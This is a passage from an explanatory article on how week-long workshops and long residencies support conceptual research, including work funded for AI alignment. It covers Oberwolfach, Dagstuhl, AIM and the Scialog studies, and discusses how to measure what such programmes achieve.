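# Short workshops and long residencies for conceptual research: what each produces, and how to use them in AI alignment

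## Research formats from one week to one year

Mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and others who work mostly with ideas need little equipment. For about a century, institutes have offered them time in one place with the right colleagues. The shortest format is the workshop, a meeting of invited researchers that lasts about a week or less. The longest is the residency, a stay of one month to one year at an institute, with few other duties. Small teams also come for two or three weeks, and newcomers to a field attend schools or take up fellowships.

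Funders of alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have begun to pay for the same kinds of gathering. Much of the field still lacks settled definitions, so some of the work it needs is conceptual, meaning a new definition, framework, problem statement or proof idea that other people can build on.

Funders have to choose between bringing fifty people together for a week and keeping one or two people at an institute for a year, because the two cost about the same. The Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach, a German institute that hosts visiting mathematicians, measures its capacity in person-weeks, so fifty guests for a week use about as much of it as one guest for a year. The accounts in Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Stellungnahme zum Mathematischen Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach (MFO)* (2024), an official evaluation of the institute,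 allow a rough estimate of the cost. Oberwolfach spent about €4.5 million in 2022 and has room for about 2,820 person-weeks a year. That is about €1,600 per guest per week, or €80,000 for a fifty-person workshop, which is roughly what a postdoctoral researcher costs a German university for a year. This figure understates the full cost of a workshop, because most guests travel at their own or their university's expense and are paid by their home institutions, while a long residency usually has to include a stipend.

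### One week: Oberwolfach and Dagstuhl

Oberwolfach, in the Black Forest, was founded in 1944 and became the model for several later institutes. It has no permanent research posts or long-term research projects of its own, and its scientific work consists of choosing whom to host. Its director and vice director are professors at Tübingen and Darmstadt who work part-time at the institute, and most of its 35 employees run the library, computers, kitchen and guest rooms.

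The institute mainly runs week-long workshops. MFO's *Jahresbericht Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 43 of them in 2024, each with up to 48 people, or 24 when two half-size workshops share a week. About 2,500 people took part across all the institute's programmes that year, some 6% of them online. That total is somewhat below the "nearly 3,000" in the official evaluation.

A team of specialists proposes a workshop's subject and a provisional guest list by the end of July, for a week two years later. A Scientific Committee of 20 to 25 unpaid mathematicians decides in the autumn and accepts about half of the proposals. The director then invites each guest by name. Five places per workshop are open only to doctoral students and people who finished their doctorate within the past two years. The guests are otherwise fairly senior. In the first three workshops of 2023, the average participant had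 held a doctorate for almost nineteen years.

The days mix talks with discussion, brainstorming and the start of joint work. Guests eat together, can use a large mathematical library, and can continue discussions at blackboards indoors or outdoors. MFO's *Workshops*, the institute's own description of the format, gives chance a large role. A talk on the background of a result may give a listener an idea for a different problem, or two people from different backgrounds may discover in a discussion that they care about the same question. The institute regards making such chance discoveries more likely as one of its main purposes. It does not expect anyone to finish a proof there, and considers the writing-up better done at home. It does want an extended abstract of one to three pages for each talk, which it publishes in the *Oberwolfach Reports*. The participants decide whether and where to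 publish anything more. The American Institute of Mathematics also runs week-long workshops, with fewer lectures and more time for groups to work on open problems.

For subjects too new to wait two years, Oberwolfach runs mini-workshops for up to 16 people, and it held twelve of them in 2024. Organisers apply only half a year ahead and hear back about three weeks after the deadline, but the acceptance rate is lower, at 40% or a little under. Typical aims are to understand a recent development, check the long proof of an important result, or work together on a few connected open problems. Because the groups are so small, most participants present and argue.

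In the late 1980s the German Informatics Society noticed how many computer scientists were going to Oberwolfach and decided that the field needed its own meeting place. Schloss Dagstuhl opened in 1990, in and around a manor house in the rural north of the Saarland. Its main event, the Dagstuhl Seminar, is a workshop in the sense used above, with about 30 or 45 invited people meeting for three or five days. The centre held a record 80 seminars in 2025, often two at once, with 2,630 guests on site, according to its *Jahresbericht Annual Report 2025* (2026).

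Twice a year, teams of up to four organisers propose a topic and a guest list to Dagstuhl, and its Scientific Directorate decides on the proposals at a two-day meeting. In 2025 it accepted 83 of 159 proposals. Successful organisers then wait 10 to 22 months for their week. The centre would prefer a wait of 6 to 18 months and turns down proposals partly to keep the queue from growing. It looks for subjects that existing conferences do not serve well, and for a mix of research communities, regions and ages. In 2025, 49% of the scientists who came had never been to a Dagstuhl seminar before.

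The remote setting helps to keep people together. *Trip report* (2025), by an organiser of a September 2025 seminar, describes a two-hour train ride from Frankfurt airport to a small station, then a taxi, because no public transport goes to the house. The nearest town is half an hour away on foot. Guests share meals, lounges and a library. For most seminars, the library sets out books the participants have written, about 40 on average. Afterwards the organisers contribute a report that summarises the discussions and talks, and the centre publishes it openly. Dagstuhl also runs a few Perspectives Workshops, in which 25 to 30 senior people discuss the state of a whole field instead of their latest results. Each workshop produces a manifesto on open problems and research directions for the next five to ten years.

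Both institutes went partly online during the pandemic. Oberwolfach's managers concluded that workshops with many remote participants could not match the interaction of a week in person. They also tried week-long hybrid meetings of 7 to 12 people split between Oberwolfach and the organisers' own institutions. The outside reviewers agreed with dropping these because they took a lot of effort and produced a limited exchange of ideas. Oberwolfach kept the tandem workshop, in which two groups of 16 to 24 people meet at distant sites, talk face to face at each site, and share some lectures by video.

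Some one-week events are for teaching. In the Oberwolfach Seminars, held six times a year, leading specialists introduce 24 doctoral students and postdocs to a fast-moving subject. In the *Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, or study group, about 50 people, including senior ones, each prepare and give a talk on a subject they do not yet know, with guidance from experts. It meets three times a year, on a different topic each time.

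### From a few weeks to a year

Oberwolfach also lets existing groups of two to four mathematicians stay for one to four weeks as Research Fellows, working on a project they have chosen in advance. They have no set programme and usually publish their results as preprints in the institute's own series. The institute decides on applications in about six weeks and accepts roughly 70% of them, a higher rate than for any of its workshops. Postdocs can also apply for a Leibniz Fellowship, which lasts up to three months and can pay as much as a postdoctoral salary. About half of those applicants succeed. In 2024 the institute supported 33 Research Fellows projects and seven Leibniz Fellows. These longer stays use 11% of its capacity, while workshops and mini-workshops use 78%. This split reflects the institute's mission and its building, which has 50 guest rooms for week-long stays and eight apartments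 for long ones, so it isn't evidence about which format works better.

Mathematicians go to other institutes for stays of a semester or a year. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, founded in 1930, gives its visiting members an office, a stipend and almost no obligations beyond living nearby during term. Members apply individually and the permanent faculty choose them. In most years its School of Mathematics also runs a special programme on one subject, so many of the visitors work on related questions at the same time. The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley, founded in 1982 as the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute, is organised around such programmes. A team of organisers proposes a subject, a scientific committee selects among the proposals, and a few dozen members stay for a semester that includes a workshop or two. The Isaac Newton Institute in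 Cambridge, which opened in 1992, works in much the same way.

A special programme schedules much less of the day than Oberwolfach does. There may be a seminar and there is usually tea, but members decide how to spend the rest of their time. They can work for a month on something that fails without having to report on it. They don't have to produce anything specific by the end, although they normally thank the institute in their papers.

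The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico combines all these lengths. A group of scientists, many from the nearby Los Alamos laboratory, founded it in 1984 to study complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from any one part. It has no departments or tenure. A small resident faculty and a group of postdocs work there all year, while an external faculty of roughly a hundred people hold posts at other universities and visit for days or months. The institute also organises workshops and working groups. A working group is a small team that meets several times, usually for a few days or a week, and whose members go home to work between meetings. The institute's Complex Systems Summer School, which dates from 1988, gives graduate students and postdocs about four weeks of lectures and group projects. Someone can therefore come first as a student, return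 for a working group and later join the external faculty. Oberwolfach and Dagstuhl, which have no research staff of their own, are not set up to offer this path.

Alignment fellowships, of which MATS is the best known, fund newcomers to do research under a mentor for about two to twelve months. Applicants usually answer written questions or complete a test task, and the mentors choose among them. Fellows spend most of the day on their own project, often in an office shared with others in the same intake, and meet their mentor about once a week. Organisers expect some visible output at the end, usually a paper or a written report together with a talk, and some fellows can apply for an extension. The closest older format is perhaps the summer school, but fellows are there to produce research from the start.

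### What the official evaluations examined

Oberwolfach and Dagstuhl both belong to the Leibniz Association, whose 96 member institutes receive joint funding from the German federal and state governments. In return, the association's Senate has outside experts review each institute at least every seven years. The institute writes an account of itself, the experts visit and write a report, the institute may reply, and the Senate then advises the governments on whether to continue funding it. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Leibniz-Einrichtungen in Müncheberg, Leipzig, Oberwolfach und Wadern evaluiert* (2024), published on 19 March, describes this procedure and reports that the Senate recommended continued funding for both institutes in their latest reviews.

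Reviewers visited Oberwolfach for two days in May 2023 to assess its programmes, selection of proposals, finances, staff, facilities and governance. They rated the workshops, longer stays and training weeks all as excellent. Workshop series with similar titles and the same organisers kept coming back, so the reviewers asked for a limit on how often one person may organise. They also wanted researchers at every career stage to be able to ask for a place. The review also covered the share of women among participants and organisers, which had risen from 13.5% in 2013–2015 to 21% in 2020–2022.

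The reviewers wrote that "many novel approaches in mathematics can be traced back to Oberwolfach", but they gave no examples or count. Their other evidence was the institute's reputation, the Fields medallists among its guests, and the institutes that have copied it. These are reasonable signs of quality but little evidence that the workshops caused the good work, since a committee that invites the best people in a field will have guests who do good work whatever happens during the week. The reviewers did not compare the teams the committee accepted with those it turned down, and did not recommend that the institute follow up what came of its meetings.

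The Senate's published summary credits the Dagstuhl seminars with an outstanding contribution to the networking of computer scientists and mentions about 3,000 visitors a year. Schloss Dagstuhl's own announcement (2024) stressed the reviewers' praise for the seminars' international reputation. The Senate's summary does not estimate how many papers or partnerships would have been missing without the seminars. Dagstuhl's public list of publications that came out of its seminars grew by 153 articles in 2025, and a separate study has looked at co-authorship among participants. The list shows what followed a seminar, but some of those articles would presumably have appeared anyway.

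| Format | Length | People |
|---|---|---|
| Oberwolfach workshop | 1 week | up to 48 (24 at half size) |
| Oberwolfach mini-workshop | 1 week | up to 16 |
| Dagstuhl Seminar | 3 or 5 days | about 30 or 45 |
| Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop | up to 1 week | 25–30 |
| Oberwolfach Seminar (training) | 1 week | 24 |
| Oberwolfach *Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (training) | 1 week | about 50 |
| Oberwolfach Research Fellows | 1–4 weeks | 2–4 |
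| Oberwolfach Leibniz Fellows | up to 3 months | 1, or a small group |
| Special programme at a mathematics institute | a semester or a year | a few dozen |
| Santa Fe working group | a few days to a week, repeated | a small team |
| Santa Fe summer school | about 4 weeks | several dozen |
| Alignment fellowship | about 2–12 months | 1 fellow per project, often in a larger intake |

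## Stating the aim and choosing a fair measure

The reviewers who visited Oberwolfach had to judge whether the institute was good, and its reputation and guest list gave them a fair idea. A funder choosing between a week-long workshop and a year-long residency has the narrower task of deciding what the programme should change and how to tell whether it did. It helps to write this down before choosing a length, because otherwise the aim tends to become a description of whatever format the organisers already know how to run.

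*Ten simple rules for measuring the impact of workshops* (Sufi, Duckles and colleagues, 2018), a guide that grew out of a meeting of experienced organisers, recommends stating what an event should produce and, separately, what difference that should make. A usable aim names the people it concerns, the change expected in them, a date and something an outsider could check. Instead of "Advance the theory of AI alignment", which has none of these, organisers could write "Within five years, at least two groups that sent nobody to the workshop will be using a definition its participants wrote", which has all four. They can also see from this aim what they need to record.

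People who run programmes for conceptual research usually want one or more of three outputs. A durable result is one that other researchers still use or extend several years later. In most studies, a new collaboration means two people writing a paper together for the first time. A new researcher is someone who did not work in the field before the programme and is doing research in it some years afterwards.

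A format can do well on one of the three outputs and badly on another. Oberwolfach's Research Fellows bring their own team and project, so they may well finish a proof, but they will rarely find a new co-author and they train nobody. An *Arbeitsgemeinschaft* teaches its members a new subject and is not expected to produce new theorems. A Dagstuhl Seminar has many first-time guests, so it is a good place to meet people, but it is a poor place to learn a field from scratch. These are expectations based on how the formats are designed, not measurements. Adding the three outputs into one score would hide the choice a funder has to make, which depends on whether the field is short of ideas, contacts or people.

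### Recognising a conceptual result

Other specialists can check a proof within months, but it is much harder to judge whether a new definition matters. In 2008 ten theoretical computer scientists complained that their field's main conferences undervalued conceptual work. Aaronson, one of the ten, published their text as *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*. They called an aspect of a paper conceptual if its author can explain it briefly, with little notation, yet it changes how people see the subject. Examples are a new problem, a new way of modelling a familiar object, or a connection between two known problems. Such an idea looks obvious once people understand it, and reviewers forget that it wasn't obvious before. The signatories suggested that anyone who dismisses a paper as obvious should have to say whether its ideas were obvious to them before they read it.

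One reader disagreed in the comments, saying that a committee of theorists could judge a proof but could not know whether it would change the minds of physicists or economists. Another, who supported the statement, warned that the final verdict on a concept takes years or even decades. Oded Goldreich, one of the signatories, argued in *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009) that reviewers drift towards technical difficulty because it is easier to assess and argue about than the importance of an idea. These points suggest that a panel meeting on the last day of a workshop will mostly reward hard proofs, and that it is better to wait and see who uses the idea.

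The three signs to look for are that other people adopt the definition, restate old problems in it, and carry it into neighbouring fields. NP-completeness, which describes the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, showed all three. Stephen Cook introduced the idea in 1971, Richard Karp showed a year later that 21 familiar problems fitted it, and biologists and economists now use it to explain why some of their calculations are so slow.

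Researchers have begun to trace this kind of uptake in the text of papers. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers for the first appearance of each word and phrase, then counted the later papers that reused it. For example, 19,495 later papers reused "perceptron". Only a small minority of the papers that reuse a new term cite the paper that introduced it, and they become less likely to do so as the years pass.

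Searching abstracts for a concept's name can credit whoever first printed the name and miss the people who had the idea. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, looked at 880 founding papers and found that in 78.8% of them, the title and abstract do not contain the phrase by which people now know the idea. Other people usually supply the name later, so an evaluator should ask someone in the field what the idea is called today.

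*Triadic Novelty* (Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) found that papers introducing a new topic in research on philanthropy and non-profit organisations were often weakly recognised unless later papers took the topic up. The study covers one small field, far from mathematics, but it is a reason to note who wrote the first follow-up to a workshop's idea as well as who had the idea.

### Where the easy measures go wrong

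Citations come too late for most evaluations. *Citation Statistics* (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2009) examined more than three million mathematics citations and found that roughly 90% of citations to a journal fell outside the two-year window used in the standard journal ranking. About half went to work from the previous decade and another quarter to work from the decade before that. A reply to the report, *Comment* (2009), put a suitable window for mathematics and statistics at roughly 10 to 20 years.

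New ideas seem to take longer than ordinary ones to gain recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed about a million articles from 2001 and called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, they report that over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of reaching the most-cited 1% of their field. In the first three years, though, highly novel papers were less likely to do so, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years to overtake ordinary ones. The extra citations came mainly from other fields. Journal pairs are a crude measure of conceptual novelty, but the delay is what one would expect if people must first learn to use a new definition.

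However, the studies covered in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found that short citation windows give much the same picture as long ones in aggregate, and that long-delayed recognition is exceptional. Even in mathematics, Adler and colleagues found that averages over two, five and ten years gave broadly similar rankings of the 100 most-cited journals. But a few unusual papers that take ten years to catch on hardly change a ranking of whole journals, and those are the papers that organisers of a conceptual workshop hope for.

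Citation counts also miss much of the credit that successful ideas receive. Meng and colleagues counted physics papers that clearly used an idea without citing its source, and found about one such hidden citation for every explicit one. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had almost nine hidden citations for every explicit one. Citations are still informative, since the founding papers averaged 434 explicit citations, against 1.4 for physics papers in general. A paper with many citations has probably mattered to someone, but a low count after three years is very weak evidence that a paper didn't matter.

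Paper counts are available sooner, but they count a minor extension and a founding definition equally. They are also easy to inflate. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) describes how a few people who cite themselves heavily, or agree to cite each other, can skew the figures in a field with so few papers and citations. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) discusses a book whose contributors think heavy reliance on metrics tempts even honest researchers to game them. Many of the contributors want expert judgement alongside the numbers. The topologist William Thurston objected to the idea of output itself, arguing in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians are there to advance human understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, also argues that understanding is what people ultimately want from mathematics. By that standard,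 a workshop that produced one clear page could be more successful than one that produced ten papers.

Participants' satisfaction is the easiest thing to collect and probably the least informative about research. *Bringing together African & European research communities with an inclusive astronomy conference* (2024) describes a conference whose organisers asked people whether they would like to come to another. Four months later, the organisers knew informally of several new collaborations but said they could not yet establish the long-term impact. Sufi and colleagues caution that people give answers that will please the organiser, and that those who reply may differ from those who don't. Participants' confidence in the subject can also fall for a good reason, because they discover how much they didn't know.

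### Why counting breakthroughs will not settle it

It is tempting to ignore all these proxies and count breakthroughs. Suppose that one ordinary workshop in 200 leads to a breakthrough and that a better format doubles the rate to one in 100. Both rates are invented, though they don't seem unduly gloomy. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the two rates. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a funder needs about this many workshops of each kind:

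*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which come from the chosen error levels. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, the bracket is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so *n* is about 4,700 for each format. The funder would need about 9,300 workshops in all, which would take more than 200 years at Oberwolfach's pace of 43 a year. As a rule of thumb, detecting a doubling in the rate of any rare event takes about 24 divided by the ordinary rate in workshops for each format.

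A smaller trial can easily favor the worse format. If a funder ran 100 workshops of each kind, the better format would come out ahead less than half the time, the two would tie about a third of the time, and the worse format would lead roughly 18% of the time. In more than a fifth of such trials, neither format would produce a breakthrough.

Detecting a change in a more common outcome takes far fewer workshops. If the share of workshops whose problem statement an outside group takes up rose from 20% to 40%, about 80 workshops of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, which is under four years of Oberwolfach's programme. But nobody knows how closely such outcomes track eventual breakthroughs, so a funder who measures them is assuming a link and should say so.

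### What would have happened anyway

Even a reliable count would not show what a programme caused. Showing that requires the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done without the programme. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The difficulty is the selection effect, a difference between participants and others that existed before the programme began. In the following invented example, a workshop invites 40 people; 30 come and 10 decline.

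| Invented example: papers per person per year | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Invitees who declined | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Average researcher in the field | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best estimate of the workshop's effect on paper counts is zero. Attendees each published a fifth of a paper a year less than before, but people who stayed at home slowed down by the same amount. An organiser could make the workshop look useful by comparing attendees with the field, since they publish nearly three times as much as their peers, and a sceptic could make it look harmful by comparing attendees only with their own past. Both comparisons mislead because the committee invited people who were already productive, at a time when they were especially busy.

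This is close to what happened at Dagstuhl. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) matched the centre's invitation records from the 2000s with a database of about 850,000 computer science authors. On a measure that combines how much people publish with how central their co-authors are, the median invitee scored about sixteen times as high as the median uninvited author. Invitees' output rose until around the time of the seminar and tended to decline a few years later, whether or not they had attended. There was no lasting rise in collaboration among attendees. The same was true of early-career researchers, and of ten seminars that brought together people who had rarely worked together.

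The study is better at showing the selection effect than at ruling out a benefit. Forty people form 780 possible pairs, so if three pairs wrote their first joint paper after a seminar, the share of pairs with a joint paper would rise by less than half a percentage point. That could be a very good result for a week's seminar and still be too small for the study to detect.

### Which comparisons to trust

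Participants' stories, including alumni surveys such as those of the MATS fellowship, are the weakest evidence of a program's effect. Someone who credits a workshop with an idea may be right, but can't know what they would have thought of if they had stayed home. Stories are still the best source on how an idea came about, and they are easy to collect.

Before-and-after counts use figures that someone else can check. But they understate a programme's effect whenever organisers invite people at a peak in their output, as Dagstuhl seems to have done, because some decline would follow anyway. For newcomers they overstate the effect, since a bright student will usually publish more two years later with or without a fellowship.

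Comparing attendees with invitees who declined is stronger, because the same committee chose both groups, but the reasons for declining can still bias the result. Staudt and colleagues found that those who accepted had already written a larger share of their joint papers with other members of the group than those who declined, so the two groups are not directly comparable in studies of collaboration. Another useful comparison for funders is with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Dagstuhl rejected nearly half of its proposals in 2025, and some must have been almost as good as the weakest it accepted.

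Cancelled meetings give an even fairer comparison, because people don't choose whether to miss them. In 2012, for example, a hurricane forced American political scientists to call off their annual meeting. But such cancellations are rare, and funders can't plan them.

Random assignment is the strongest design. If 60 applicants look equally good and there are 30 places, the organisers can draw lots and follow all 60. They can also randomly assign people to groups within a meeting, much as the conferences in *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) prescribed who interacted with whom, but this tests the effect of the grouping, not whether the meeting was worth holding. Even with a lottery, thirty people in each group may be enough to detect a large effect on who stays in a field, but are too few to detect even a large one on breakthroughs.

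### What to record

Sufi and colleagues think that the effort spent on follow-up should suit the event's size and cost, and that imperfect follow-up is better than none. Most of what follows takes an organiser a few hours, if they start before sending invitations and ask people's permission to keep the records.

**Before**

- Write the aim, with its date and its outside check, and say which of the three outputs matters most.
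- Keep the full invitation list, including who declined and why, and the applicants who narrowly missed a place.
- Note which invitees have already written papers together, and what each has published in the past three years.
- Ask newcomers what they will do over the next year if they don't get a place. This is the cheapest evidence about the counterfactual.

**During**

- Record who worked with whom, and how the organisers formed the groups.
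- Write down each new definition, problem statement or conjecture, with the date, the people in the room and whatever provisional name they used.
- On the last day, have everyone write down what they intend to do next. Sufi and colleagues suggest posting these notes back to people two to four months later as a reminder; keep a copy.

**Five years after**

- Look up attendees, decliners and near-misses with equal care. Count first-time co-authors, and check who is still doing research in the field.
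- For each idea on the list, find out who outside the room uses it, under what name, and whether anyone has restated an older problem in it or taken it into another field.
- Ask two or three specialists who did not attend to judge the ideas, mixed with others from the same years, without telling them which came from the programme.
- If durable results were the aim, set a date to look again at ten years.

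## Running a one-week workshop that starts new work

Organisers who want a week to produce new collaborations can copy a procedure that the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) has worked out over more than 400 workshops. The format goes back to a 1996 meeting in Seattle on the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrey, who proposed the meeting and later became the institute's director, wanted the experts to make progress together instead of reporting their latest results, though many of the speakers doubted that mathematicians could work this way. In *AIM*, the institute's staff (Donaldson, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describe the method in enough detail for others to follow.

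### Planning from a year ahead

A workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) lasts five days and has at most 28 participants. Two to four organisers write a proposal of about three pages, naming a specific mathematical goal and 15 to 20 people who might come. AIM treats a longer list as a warning sign, because organisers who can easily name 30 people may have chosen too broad a goal. AIM pays for travel, hotels and meals and sends the invitations, so the organisers need no other grant and can spend their time on the mathematics.

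AIM staff then hold three calls with the organisers. Each call begins with a discussion of the mathematics, during which the staff mostly listen, and ends with homework.

- About a year ahead, the organisers explain which open questions they want to tackle. Their homework is a description for the website and a first list of about 22 people to invite.
- About five months ahead, applications close and the second call reviews them. About a quarter of the places go to people who applied openly. The organisers then put together a reading list.
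- About a month ahead, they decide which talks would help in the first few days and who could give them.

The open applications also give evaluators a list of near-misses to follow up.

### From Monday to Friday

The workshop has two talks each morning and none in the afternoon. The organisers commission the talks, usually to introduce a tool or a point of view that the rest of the group will need, and ask speakers not to present their latest theorem. Talks nominally last 50 minutes but usually run to 75 or more because of questions. The organisers fix only the first five or six talks in advance and choose the Thursday and Friday speakers during the week, once they can see what people need. Michelle Manes, now AIM's deputy director, first came as a participant in 2008. On the Wednesday, she was asked to give a talk the next day explaining a paper she had used in her dissertation, and the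 audience kept interrupting because they wanted to use it.

On Monday afternoon everyone spends about three hours making a list of open problems. Someone describes a problem from their seat, and others suggest references, special cases or a sharper wording. Only the moderator may write on the board, and only once the problem seems clear. A note-taker prepares a careful version, which AIM publishes. A session produces 8 to 38 problems. AIM has also tried letting people write up their own problems, having the moderator take dictation, and having small groups brainstorm separately. All three led to less discussion and weaker lists.

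From Tuesday to Friday, participants spend the afternoons in groups of four to six, working on problems from the list. They choose their groups each day after lunch, and a group may stay together all week. Each group reports briefly to everyone at the start of the next afternoon. When AIM introduced the groups, participants complained that they wanted more talks or did not want to split up, but they found the groups useful once they joined them.

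On Friday the whole workshop discusses what should happen next, such as a grant proposal or another meeting. Because people have moved between groups, it may be unclear who belongs to which project. AIM therefore asks people to say openly which projects they want to continue with, and each group has to accept everyone who opts in. Otherwise, two people could write a paper without including the person who had the idea.

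### Forming groups with two votes

Organisers worry that free choice will put everyone on the same problem, so AIM uses a two-round vote. An organiser lists about ten problems on the board, announces that the aim is to form groups of four to six, and briefly describes each problem. In round one, people vote for every problem they would be happy to work on for a few hours. In round two, each person has one vote, and the organiser goes through the problems from least to most popular. A problem with fewer than two votes gets no group, and a lone voter gets the vote back. Two voters can work together or take their votes back, and three or more form a group.

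In the following invented example, 12 people choose among five problems.

| Problem, in round-two order | Round one | Round two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 1 | no group; the voter gets the vote back |
| D | 3 | 3 | group of three |
| C | 5 | 2 | both voters take their votes back |
| B | 6 | 4 | group of four |
| A | 8 | 5 | group of five |

Everyone ends up in a group on a problem they chose, and the most popular problem has five people instead of eight. The person who wanted E and the two who wanted C could safely try those first, because the more popular problems came later. If the organiser had started with A, all eight of its supporters might have joined, leaving four people for the other problems. The first round probably also helps by showing people which groups will be crowded. Problems that don't get a group can be offered again the next day.

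This explanation is a guess. Donaldson and colleagues write of the method that "we can't really explain why it works", and they say the success of the whole workshop remains a little mysterious.

### What AIM counts as success

AIM considers a workshop successful if most participants start work on new problems, typically with new collaborators, and the work continues long after they go home. Donaldson and colleagues add that major progress should come sooner than it otherwise would. AIM does not expect anyone to solve a problem during the week.

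An outsider could check most of this from the Friday lists by asking, a year later, which groups are still working and which of their members had not worked together before. The staff say the workshops succeed "with great consistency", and AIM lists the papers that came out of its meetings, but the staff don't give the share of participants who carry on. Their claim about faster progress needs a comparison group, and they don't offer one. The strongest evidence that how people spend their time at a meeting affects who works together comes from a different series of meetings.

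### Who teamed up at the Scialog conferences

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit American funder, runs three-day conferences called Scialogs. Each brings together about 50 early-career scientists and about ten senior scientists who lead discussions. Participants first meet in groups of about ten for 75 minutes, then in small groups of three or four. Software assigns the groups, mixing disciplines and keeping people who know each other out of the same small group. The corporation's *The Science of Scialog* (2022) reports that each small group is assigned to discuss what working together would look like. At the end, people form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money. A conference typically produces 20 to 35 proposals, of which five to eight are funded.

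In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Emma Zajdela and colleagues, some of them on the funder's staff, studied the first conference in each of four series. These conferences had 254 participants and 4,897 pairs who could have teamed up. The study counted two people as collaborators if they were on the same proposal at the end of the meeting, which is a much earlier and weaker sign of collaboration than a joint paper.

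The study measured contact between two people as 2*T*/*N* minutes for each session they shared, where *T* is the session's length in minutes and *N* is the total number of participants. Half an hour in a group of four therefore counts as 15 minutes, as does 75 minutes in a group of ten. On average, pairs who teamed up had 63% more contact than pairs who did not, equivalent to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four or an extra 45 minutes in a group of twelve.

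That difference could have arisen just because the software had put well-matched people together. To test this, the researchers compared the real schedule with others that the software scored almost equally well, any of which the organisers might have picked. For one conference, they combined 50 alternatives for the larger sessions with 50 for the small ones, making 2,500 schedules. They then calculated how much contact the pairs who had really teamed up would have had under each one. If contact made no difference, the real schedule should rank somewhere in the middle. Instead, the pairs would have had less contact under more than 99% of the alternatives. The only exceptions kept the same small groups as the real conference and changed the larger sessions.

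This is good evidence that the small groups influenced who teamed up. It is weaker than it may seem, because the 2,500 schedules contain only about 50 arrangements of the small groups. The real arrangement ranked first, which would happen by luck about one time in 50.

Zajdela and colleagues compared pairs of strangers who shared a small session to pairs of strangers who did not, but would have under at least one alternative schedule. Sharing a session raised the probability of teaming up from 0.017 (uncertainty range 0.0085 to 0.028) to 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21), or from roughly one pair in 60 to one in seven.

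Sharing a small session may mostly affect whom people work with, rather than whether they find a partner. Scialog participants come to write proposals, and nearly nine in ten at the in-person meetings do, so partners who met in a small session might well have written proposals with other people if they hadn't. There was also no significant link in the study between how much contact a pair had and whether their proposal won funding. Seating plans can therefore steer people towards partners they would not otherwise have found, but the study doesn't show that the resulting projects are better.

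### A model of two people meeting

The same paper offers a simple model of how contact might lead to a partnership. Let *P* be the probability that two people will team up. Let *i* be the intensity of their contact, from 0 when they are apart to 1 when they are talking alone together; in a session of *N* people it is 2/*N*. In the linear version, *P* changes over time as follows:

d*P*/d*t* = *S* *i* (1 − *P*) − *W* *P* (1 − *i*)

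The first term raises *P* towards 1 at a strengthening rate *S* while the two people are in contact. The second lowers it towards 0 at a weakening rate *W* while they are apart.

With illustrative values of *S* = 0.5 and *W* = 1, a pair who start at zero reach a *P* of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39, after one unit of time in full contact. After one further unit apart, *P* falls to 0.39 × e^(−1), or 0.14. If contact continued indefinitely, *P* would settle at about 0.33 in a group of four and about 0.09 in a group of twelve.

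In the linear version, people who stop meeting eventually forget each other completely, which is unrealistic. The preferred version therefore has two resting levels when people are apart, a low one and a higher "memory" level, with a barrier halfway between them. Contact lowers the barrier, and above a critical intensity the barrier disappears. If a pair are past the halfway point when they part, they settle at the memory level. Otherwise they slip back to the low one.

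Suppose the low level is 0 and the memory level is 0.6, so the barrier is at 0.3. A pair who part at 0.39 are past the barrier, so their probability drifts up to 0.6 instead of falling to 0.14. If they had talked for half as long, they would have reached only about 0.22 and drifted back to 0. The continued rise after people part is odd, but one can read it as the time they take to decide.

The threshold version fitted the data better than seven alternatives at all four conferences, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. At the astrophysics conference, where participants already knew each other best, a formula using only prior acquaintance did nearly as well. The researchers expect the threshold version to work best among people with little previous contact.

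The two versions differ on when an organiser should schedule conversations. In the linear version, a conversation counts for more on the last day than on the first, whereas in the threshold version, one long conversation early in the week can be enough and several brief ones may achieve nothing. The version that fits better favours long conversations in small groups, although the study included no experiment on timing.

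Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, found that 52 of nearly 114,000 possible trios at the same conferences formed teams. Half an hour together as a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team. When only one pair of the three had met, the same amount of contact was associated with 2.4 times higher odds. Even a trio that had spent the half hour together had only about a one in 900 chance of forming a team. Zajdela and Landry say these results are not causal evidence, but the results give organisers a reason to put three promising people in a room together instead of arranging for them to meet in pairs.

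### Choices for the organiser

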